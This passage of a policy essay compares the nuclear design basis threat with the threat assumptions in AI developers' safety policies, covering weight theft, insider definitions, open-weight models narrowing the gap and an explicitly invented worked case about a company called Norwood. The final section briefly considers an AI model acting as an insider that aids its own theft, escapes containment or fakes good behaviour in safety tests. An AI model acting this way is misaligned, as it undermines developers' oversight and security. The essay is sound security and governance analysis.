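No regulator has publicly set an equivalent of the DBT for AI developers, so each company largely decides for itself which attackers to prepare for and writes those assumptions into a safety policy. Much of the vocabulary for theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND wrote the report because companies had begun to promise security in proportion to their models' dangers, and outsiders could not tell which attackers a given set of measures would stop.

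### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They worked in four steps:

1. They defined five grades of attacker, called operational capacities, by the resources and skills behind a single operation. Each grade has all the abilities of the grades below it.
2. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Nearly all had happened somewhere, or most of the experts who commented thought them likely.
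3. With the experts, they scored how feasible each method was for each grade, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with basic security.
4. They defined five security levels, each of which should stop the matching grade of attacker. A defence against a particular method first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it.

| Grade | Typical attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
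| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

At level 3, a company must reduce the number of people who can access the weights and require those people to use software that hinders copying. At level 4, it must also isolate the stored weights and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

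The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about states. RAND thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high, partly because many national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's third grade of attacker combines two very different ones, a criminal gang abroad and an employee with a grudge, because defending against either costs about the same. A company that prepares for the gang but only for some employees falls between two of RAND's levels.

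RAND provides a scale of grades but leaves others to decide which grade a company must withstand. The NRC's commissioners make the equivalent decision for power plants, whereas AI companies usually make it themselves.

A thief who learns the techniques that developers use to build better models may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a few stolen ideas could save a rival years of work. The paper identifies 44 ways to steal such ideas and defines five more security levels. Weights fill terabytes, but an employee can give away an idea in conversation or at a conference, and experts rated methods that rely on people as highly feasible even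 for the weakest attackers. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels this could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, and companies might need government help.

For the weights themselves, a group of security specialists called the SL5 Task Force is drafting a standard for RAND's highest level.

### Three companies' assumptions

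In December 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the safety policies of the twelve companies that had published one by then. The table uses the versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies from that comparison, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Assumption | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
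|---|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| Who might use it to make a new one | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | An expert | No separate threshold |
| Who might steal the weights | Opportunistic thieves at the lowest threshold, leading states at the highest | Not named in the threshold, which calls for "appropriate security controls" | The attackers behind the RAND level recommended for each misuse capability |

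All three companies ask how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do, so each needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI. A fixed baseline stops a company from arguing that its model adds little because rival models are already as dangerous.

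Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the industry than it promises to provide itself. It recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 once a model could help a well-funded team design a new weapon. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. It separated its industry recommendations from its own commitments when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which less careful companies would take the lead if a careful one slowed down alone. That justification does not depend on how capable thieves are.

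Unusually, the recommendations would also exempt companies and states from treating one another as threats to their model weights if they were bound by a credible safety regime that covered the whole industry.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. METR found that all twelve companies had some provision for updating their policies.

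Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Both triggers concern the model, so a sudden improvement in attackers' abilities doesn't require a separate analysis, although the next regular report could take it into account.

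Anthropic has no threshold for a model's ability to help hackers, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both do. In 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, says that the company's second Risk Report is 186 pages long and still has no threat model for cyberattack. Anthropic points out that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that it handles others elsewhere, a position that was easier to defend when models were less capable at hacking.

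A company can also describe its attackers correctly and still leave them a way in. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic left vetting to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the least skilled attackers it assumes. Its policy refers to people who misuse its products or steal its models' weights, and a contractor on a feedback platform is arguably doing neither.

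### The European security goal

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that all three companies have signed, calls for each developer to set a "security goal" that names the attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon do. The company decides how capable to assume these attackers are. It must review its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

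The code exempts a model from these security requirements once anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but it means another company's release can end the duty to protect a model.

### How Anthropic narrowed the insider threat

In 2025, Anthropic's policy contained a list of assumed attackers that was much closer to a DBT. The list was part of the security standard for ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. The standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, and it covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and any state that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic explained that it did not expect the model to make these attackers much more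 dangerous.

A footnote defined which employees counted, and Anthropic changed it on 14 May 2025:

| Version | Insiders the company aimed to stop | Insiders it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Most | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Those without access to systems that process model weights | Those who have such access or can request it, and any compromised by a state |
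| 3.4, July 2026 | None named at the lowest threshold; all of them at the highest, as a recommendation to the industry | None named |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of March excluded only a rare kind of spy from its standard. The May version excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a term it applies to people with access, whatever their skill. The standard therefore no longer covers an ordinary engineer who could request an hour on the right machine. Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment "a minor revision" in its public log of changes.

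Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company applied the standard as a precaution, before it was sure that the model required it.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that the standard addressed:

- For weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to follow from a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards that works on almost any request, than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they made little difference to the risk.
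- For automated AI research, the danger was that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

The first reason holds for an employee who sells the weights to one small group, but an employee who posts them online immediately gives everyone a model without safeguards. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which someone leaked one of the most capable models of its time. A leak is less likely because few employees have access, but it would do just as much harm. As critics pointed out, the second reason doesn't account for rivals. A less careful developer could steal a model that can do research and use it to speed up its own work.

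Critics also argued that the footnote undermined other parts of the standard. Criminal gangs often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own engineers may not be secure against a gang using an engineer's account. RAND's experts saw the same connection, and RAND's level 3 uses many of the same measures against insiders and gangs. The NRC faced a similar choice in 2003 and kept the violent insider in the DBT.

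The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard when it needed to. Outsiders had no way to find out whether that was true or whether Anthropic had met the standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

### Who counts as an insider

Six months later, the same footnote caused a second dispute. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued in November 2025 that Anthropic had promised under the standard to protect against corporate spies, and that spies working for these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

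Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments too. Another employee said the May change put the attack outside the policy, because executives at a cloud company could now count as Anthropic's "insiders". Habryka estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have assumed 50 to 100. The employee disagreed, having understood the footnote to mean people with authorised access to the weights. They asked around but could not find out why it was worded differently.

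Habryka accepted that such a theft was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 percent that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The confusion over the footnote is more troubling than the scenario, because an auditor can't test a company's defences against a threat assumption if the company's own staff can't say whom it covers.

The staff member promised to press for clearer wording. Instead, the February 2026 rewrite removed both the list of attackers and the footnote. Anthropic said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it preferred to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. It still promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but no longer states which insiders they should stop. Its recommendations range from precautions against "opportunistic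 theft" of the weights at the lowest threshold to protection against every insider, including the chief executive, at the highest, where models could automate AI research.

Anthropic was more open about the change than the NRC was about the two weapons it removed in 2003, because Anthropic published the old text, the new text and its reasons. But Anthropic both approved the weaker assumption and benefited from it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its policy, though readers could easily get the impression that it was binding.

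### Attackers have become more capable

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores might change substantially. Attackers have since begun to use AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. This makes RAND's scale less reliable, because it grades attackers partly by their resources, and a group with a grade 2 budget may now be able to do some of what RAND expected only from grade 3.

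On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed, and that both did original security research in the process. As of April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The hard network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a well-guarded AI company would be a harder target.

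Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption in Anthropic's 2025 standard that only about ten groups outside governments could develop new chains of attack from previously unknown flaws. If a model can do much of that research for a few hundred dollars, the number of capable groups depends on who can get such a model and remove or evade its safeguards.

Low costs also allow more attempts. RAND scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. For example, if each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). At $168 each, they would cost $3,360.

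For now, developers can monitor people who use their strongest models and block some requests. They can't do this with open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in cyber security. If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone could download a model with the abilities that the institute reported in December. The delay still helps defenders, who can use the stronger models first to find and repair flaws. But a developer's assumption that criminals have no such tool may hold for only a few months.

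### What governments contribute

The British institute gives developers a direct measurement of a new capability before criminals are known to have used it, which nuclear regulators lacked for most attackers. Its December result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber security. Under the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, that rating requires safeguards even during a model's development, so a finding about what attackers could do with a model can change what the company must do. The institute can't measure which groups want to steal a model's weights or how close they are to trying. That information comes mainly from intelligence agencies, and most of it is secret.

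Governments have also begun to require companies to publish their own safety policies and follow them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires this of large developers, whose published frameworks must include how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law makes it riskier for a company to ignore its published assumptions, but the company still chooses what they are.

The United States government tests some models itself, under undisclosed rules. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing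 System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published test could show attackers which abilities the government fears most and help developers train their models to pass. But the NRC publishes the kinds of attack in its DBT. The public has no comparable description for AI testing, so it can't tell whether American officials assume a lone amateur, a criminal gang or a foreign state when they test a model.

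## Applying the nuclear revision procedure to an AI threat assumption

AI developers have no agreed rule for when to update a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) listed this among its open research questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts the general point that as models improve, developers must change both their protections and their evidence for trusting them. Aviation engineers have a more specific method, the dynamic safety case, which ties claims to ongoing measurements so that a bad reading shows which claim to re-examine.

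*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example in which a hypothetical AI developer keeps attacking its own safeguards after release and corrects any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues add that developers must keep revisiting their assumptions about threats, but their procedure deals mainly with new ways around the safeguards. A DBT revision starts from the attacker, so it could fill that gap. The case below applies the nuclear steps to AI, which is an inference, not an established method. Its companies, models, dates and figures are invented.

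### The safety case before the change

Norwood sells access to a closed model that is good at hacking. Its safety case concerns amateurs who want to break into company networks and demand a ransom. Norwood uses Clymer and colleagues' definition of an amateur as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case also assumes that amateurs have no strong AI help apart from Norwood's model, and this is the assumption that will fail.

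Norwood estimates how much damage its model adds each year:

Added damage = N × D × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of serious attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is p₁ if amateurs can use Norwood's model with its safeguards on, and p₀ if they can't use it at all.

Clymer and colleagues derive an attacker's chance of success from the time the attacker spends. Suppose an amateur with an unprotected model would have a 10 percent chance of success after 100 hours. If bypassing the safeguards takes another 300 hours, the amateur reaches the same 10 percent only after 400 hours, and many people will have given up by then. To estimate the extra time, the developer pays a red team, testers who act as attackers, to extract answers to a set of harmful requests.

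Norwood expects 200 attempts a year and $5 million of damage from each success. It estimates that p₀ is 0.5 percent and p₁ is 1 percent. Expected damage is therefore $5 million a year without the model and $10 million with it. The $5 million increase is below Norwood's limit of $8 million.

### Trigger and screening

On 1 March another company releases Finch, an open-weight model that is nearly as good at hacking as Norwood's. Norwood's safety case requires it to start a review early, rather than wait for the yearly one, if any downloadable model can pass a particular set of hacking tests. Its staff run the tests, and Finch passes on 3 March.

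According to METR, as of December 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon had promised to review their policies at least once a year, and Microsoft had promised to discuss its policy every six months. Google DeepMind said it would act sooner if it had reason to think its policy had become inadequate, and Amazon said it would do so if technology changed significantly. Neither company specified an event that would meet its condition.

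A government warning could also be a trigger. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) explains that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep AI's hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. Their warning resembled the NRC's advisories after September 11, which went out quickly but left the official threat unchanged. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legally required incident system for AI models already in use, based partly on the approach in civilian nuclear power. Incident reports would be a useful trigger, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong, whereas Norwood's tests show what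 Finch can do in the week it comes out.

Norwood then asks which attackers Finch strengthens. Finch helps amateurs a great deal but adds little for a foreign intelligence service, which already has better hackers and tools. Norwood therefore does not change its assumptions about such services, and it records why.

Nobody has yet used Finch in an attack, so an analyst who relied on the NRC's old questions about who had used a method and how often might dismiss it, as the NRC dismissed the vehicle bomb in 1991. Under the IAEA's approach, Norwood would include credible abilities that nobody has demonstrated. Tests can supply the evidence. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Norwood also can't dismiss the amateurs on the grounds that its filters would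 stop them, since existing defences don't count at this stage.

### The revised attacker

| Attribute | Old profile | Revised profile |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Little or none | Little or none |
| Money | Under $30,000 | Under $30,000 |
| Other AI help | Models that are poor at hacking | Finch, without safeguards |
| Getting round Norwood's safeguards | Tries tricks found online | Uses Finch to invent and test new ones |
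| Requests to Norwood's model | Help with most of the attack | Help only with the steps that Finch can't do |
| Inside help at Norwood | None | None |

Norwood revises only the parts of its threat assumption that Finch affects. It does not add an amateur with a criminal gang's budget and a bribed Norwood engineer, because it knows of nobody who fits that description and the IAEA warns against combining the worst traits of different attackers.

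The profile assumes that Finch has no working safeguards, whatever its developer built in. Lackner and Kara (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that attackers can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models. They may not need to, since GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

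### Interim measures, decision and deadline

On 4 March, before its analysts have finished, Norwood switches on restrictions it chose in advance. It limits help with hacking to customers whose identity it has checked, and it bans suspicious accounts after fewer warnings. Like the NRC's interim measures of 2002, these restrictions provide protection while the new standard is still undecided.

The analysts finish the profile on 12 March without considering cost. Four days later, a committee that took no part in the analysis decides that Norwood must keep the damage its own model adds to attacks by the revised attacker below $8 million a year. Norwood can't prevent attacks that amateurs carry out with Finch alone, so it sends the analysis to the national cybersecurity agency, which agrees in writing to warn the owners of vulnerable networks.

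The deadline for permanent safeguards is 3 April, one month after the trigger. Clymer and colleagues also use one month, a figure they call arbitrary. They check it with a simulation in which someone suddenly discovers a trick that defeats all the safeguards. In their example, attackers need a long time to finish what they have started, so damage takes three months to rise above the limit and a one-month deadline is fast enough. They acknowledge that their method doesn't yet cover harm that attackers can cause much more quickly.

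Hacking can be that quick, so Norwood has to rely on the restrictions of 4 March, rather than the one-month deadline, to protect people. By the deadline, Norwood must either replace those restrictions with something better or leave them in place indefinitely.

### The retest

Norwood gives its red team a copy of Finch and repeats the evaluation. The table shows the expected damage per year and, in brackets, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

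| Situation | Without Norwood's model | With Norwood's model | Added by Norwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Finch | $5 million (0.5%) | $10 million (1%) | $5 million |
| After Finch, old safeguards | $40 million (4%) | $60 million (6%) | $20 million |
| After Finch, new safeguards | $40 million (4%) | $46 million (4.6%) | $6 million |

With the old safeguards, Norwood's unchanged model now adds $20 million in expected damage, two and a half times the limit. The new safeguards cut that to $6 million, so the safety case passes again. But total expected damage is still more than four times what it was in February, and nearly all of the increase comes from Finch.

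The result depends on what Norwood compares its model with. If it kept the world before Finch as its baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021, the added damage would be $41 million. Withdrawing the model would still leave $35 million of that, so Norwood could never pass. A fixed baseline can therefore make a company responsible for harm it cannot prevent. With a moving baseline, every dangerous open-weight release makes it easier for other developers to pass. Norwood could avoid choosing by publishing both the total added damage and its own share.

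Norwood also has to update both columns. If it raised the first figure to $40 million but kept the old $10 million for its own model, the model would appear to prevent $30 million of damage a year. That amounts to arguing that attackers no longer need Norwood's model, and it leaves out what they could do with both models together.

The next table lists the main claims in the safety case, which follow those of Clymer and colleagues, with a verdict on each. The verdicts are inferences from the invented facts.

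| Claim | After Finch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping amateurs along one route | Needs another look | Finch may supply missing steps on other routes |
| The red team's requests resemble those of real attackers | Fails | Attackers now ask for less, and their requests look more innocent |
| The safeguards in the test match those in use | Survives | Finch doesn't alter Norwood's software |
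| The red team is at least as capable and well equipped as amateurs | Fails | The original red team didn't have Finch |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Survives | This depends on the model, not the attackers |
| Account bans cost attackers as much time as Norwood estimated | Needs another look | Finch may help people open new accounts |
| The damage estimate is cautious | Fails | Attackers are more likely to succeed |
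| Norwood can correct a problem before damage passes the limit | Fails | Attackers finish sooner |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Needs another look | Finch may help thieves reach the model weights |

The top claim, that the model's added risk is below the limit, depends on all of these, so it fails until Norwood has repaired them. But Norwood can reuse the evidence for the two claims that still hold, which concern its own software and model.

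### How long an outdated assumption could last

Norwood finished 33 days after Finch came out because it had a trigger. A developer that relied on regular reviews could take much longer. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, and Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. Suppose that only closed models have an ability on the day of a review, and the reviewers assume that attackers lack it. Open-weight models catch up six or seven months later. The ability is then public for 5 (12 − 7) to 12 (18 − 6) months before the next review.

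Other estimates of the lag make the gap longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from January 2026.

| Estimated lag | Months public before a 12-month review | Months public before an 18-month review |
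|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, hacking: 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 | 11 to 12 |
| AISI, hacking: 4 to 7 months | 5 to 8 | 11 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, general ability: 4 months | 8 | 14 |

This simple calculation assumes that the ability first appears in a closed model on the day of the review. If it appeared earlier, it would become public sooner and the gap would be longer. The calculation also assumes that the average lag applies to this ability, that companies keep releasing open-weight models, and that no event prompts an early review.

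The most generous assumption here is that a new threat assumption takes effect at once. US nuclear plants got 18 months to meet the 2003 design basis threat. If AI developers got the same amount of time, attackers could have the ability for 23 to 30 months before protections against it were in place.

Reviews every six months, like Microsoft's, would close the gap entirely if the lag matches Epoch AI's figure for hacking, but would leave a two-month gap if the lag is four months. Reviewers could also assume that attackers will soon have the capabilities of today's closed models. This would work even if reviews stayed infrequent, and would resemble the IAEA's advice to design new facilities against attackers stronger than today's.

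### The debate over the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern arms races, treaties or an international agency like the IAEA, and a newer group covers domestic safety regulation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) strongly supports the analogy, calling nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI in potential for catastrophe among the industries it examines.

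Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology whose development is led by private companies, that software is much harder to track than uranium, and that AI changes faster than institutions can. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) shares the nuclear industry's principle of never relying on a single layer of protection, but takes most of its methods from cybersecurity. Even that paper proposes reassessing AI's effects on vulnerable critical services only once every one to two years. If an ability becomes public after a six-month lag, a two-year interval could leave it public for 18 months before the next reassessment.

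Hatz replies to critics that comparing the two fields can be useful even where they differ, for example by showing what won't work, but accepts that copying a policy directly requires a much closer similarity. Each part of the DBT procedure therefore needs its own justification. The verdicts below are inferences from the nuclear record and the AI sources together.

### Which parts would work for AI

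Separating threat analysis from cost decisions would cost little, since it mainly requires two documents and two groups of people. Google DeepMind combined them in its policy, though it at least admits that cost influenced its answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage that recommends security level 2 for models that could help with certain weapons, because higher levels "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted". Analysts who leave out cost need not assume a foreign intelligence service every time, because they can still ask which attackers gain most from the model, as Norwood's did. A sceptic could still object that the people who best understand what a model can do are often the people building it.

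Written criteria for leaving out attackers are harder to defend in a field that changes as fast as AI. Lackner and Kara argue that a static checklist can't keep up with AI, even for protecting nuclear plants. Government standards do go out of date. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND comparison of American security rules, cites a review which found that officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. A fixed list of questions would probably also favour attacks that have already happened. It would work better to write down the reason for each exclusion, along with the evidence that would overturn it. Norwood could act within days because it had recorded both its assumption that amateurs lacked a good hacking model and the test that would disprove it.

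A public outline with protected details works well for a threat assumption about the theft of model weights. A company can disclose which kinds of thief it defends against without describing its alarms. Keeping the assumed attacker secret helps less against misuse, because anyone with an account can probe the safeguards. There the company mainly needs to keep secret any working jailbreaks and the red team's harmful requests.

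Publishing even an outline can help an attacker. If a company announces that it doesn't defend against certain employees, a spy knows whom to recruit. AI makes this worse. The experts Lackner and Kara consulted worried most about models that combine scattered public documents about a nuclear site and fill in the redacted parts. But outsiders found the problems in Anthropic's insider footnote only because Anthropic had published it. The best compromise is probably for a company to publish the kinds of attacker it defends against and show the most revealing exclusions only to a few independent reviewers.

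Some attackers are too strong for any company to stop, so it makes sense to set a threshold above which the state is responsible. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argued that RAND's highest security level, unlike the four below it, requires industry and government to work together. But a threshold can also become an excuse. Police may reach a nuclear plant too late, but they know where to go. If thousands of amateurs use a model like Finch, the state may have nobody to send, and hospitals and water companies have to protect themselves.

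Lackner and Kara reached a similar conclusion about nuclear sites after workshops between AI companies and nuclear security experts in 2025. They want both sides to share responsibility, but expect it to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear side, partly because AI companies can't control open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body with an interest in this conclusion, funded the workshops, but the reasoning about open-weight models is sound. A threshold is worth having only if someone accepts responsibility for the threats above it, as the cybersecurity agency did in Norwood's case.

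Adversarial testing is the part of the nuclear procedure that transfers best to AI. A nuclear plant faces the NRC's mock attackers once every three years, whereas a red team can attack a model every day at little cost. The red team can also test against threats stronger than the assumed one. Today's closed models give a rough preview of what open-weight models will do in about half a year, a kind of preview nuclear regulators have never had of their attackers. Norwood could therefore let its red team use its own best model with the safeguards off. If the red team gets through, Norwood has some months to prepare for the next Finch.

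A good test result is still weak evidence, because far more people will look for holes after release than before it, and anyone who finds one can share it. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working for as long as the model is in use, let it buy jailbreaks on black markets, and forecast risk only a month ahead. They also warn that very cautious tests can raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. A test that simulates a threat stronger than the assumed one is best used as an early warning, and failing it shouldn't automatically take the model off the market.

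The NRC can also impose changes on plants that are already running, and can modify, suspend or revoke their licences. The European Commission has had some similar powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers still decide how capable an attacker they aim to withstand, so the Commission has no equivalent of the DBT to enforce. No American regulator has a standing power of this kind over AI. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, it had no published standard for the attackers a model must withstand. Mitch and colleagues find that the strongest option for the United States, government-enforced security standards, would require a new law.

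Evidence from Mitch and colleagues supports outside inspection. American health care organisations and defence contractors once assessed their own security, and when the government audited samples of them, it found that many lacked basic protections. But a regulator needs staff and independence as well as legal powers. The number of investigators enforcing the health privacy law fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are reducing the independence of nuclear regulators themselves to build power plants for AI more quickly. An AI regulator could expect similar pressure. Mitch and colleagues also found too little public data to establish which kind of regime produces the best security, so the NRC's powers are a plausible but unproven model for AI.

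### Where the comparison fails

A power company can add barriers to a plant that has run for decades, but Finch's developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The same would be true of Norwood if someone stole its weights. According to Hatz, researchers who compare computer chips with uranium concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel. A regulator could revise the assumed attacker the day after a release or theft, but even a legal power to recall models wouldn't bring back every copy.

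The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to get the threat assumption right before release, and it has to hold for as long as anyone uses the model. The government could order changes to a reactor if it had underestimated the danger, but nobody can do that with a downloaded model. In 1968 the *Siegel* court thought it unreasonable to make a company foresee every foreign attack over the life of a reactor. Developers could make the same argument about Finch, but it is weaker when a mistake can't be corrected after release. The inability to correct mistakes is a reason to assume much stronger attackers before releasing weights than before selling access to a closed model.

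People who misuse AI models are also far more numerous than people who attack nuclear plants, and they work remotely. Attackers at a plant risk death or prison, while a banned user may only have to open another account. Guards who would stop nine attacks in ten might be good enough for a plant that is never attacked, but a model that stops the same proportion of 1,000 attempts a year lets 100 through. Norwood's safety case therefore measures damage over a year, and a single mock attack could not establish whether it passes.

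The AI system may itself be a threat. Thiergart argues that companies should treat advanced models as a new type of insider. A nuclear plant can check an employee's criminal record and watch for changes in behaviour, but an AI system has no such record and could run as thousands of copies. It is also the asset being protected and, unlike uranium, could take part in its own theft. Thiergart expects strong containment to gain time, but doesn't believe any design could indefinitely hold a system far more intelligent than people.

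The assumptions about this insider can also become outdated without any outside event. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, partly on the grounds that the models of 2025 could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Finch did not undermine that claim, but Norwood's next model might. Norwood therefore has to check the claim again for every new model before the model starts work inside the company, regardless of when the next review of outside attackers is due.
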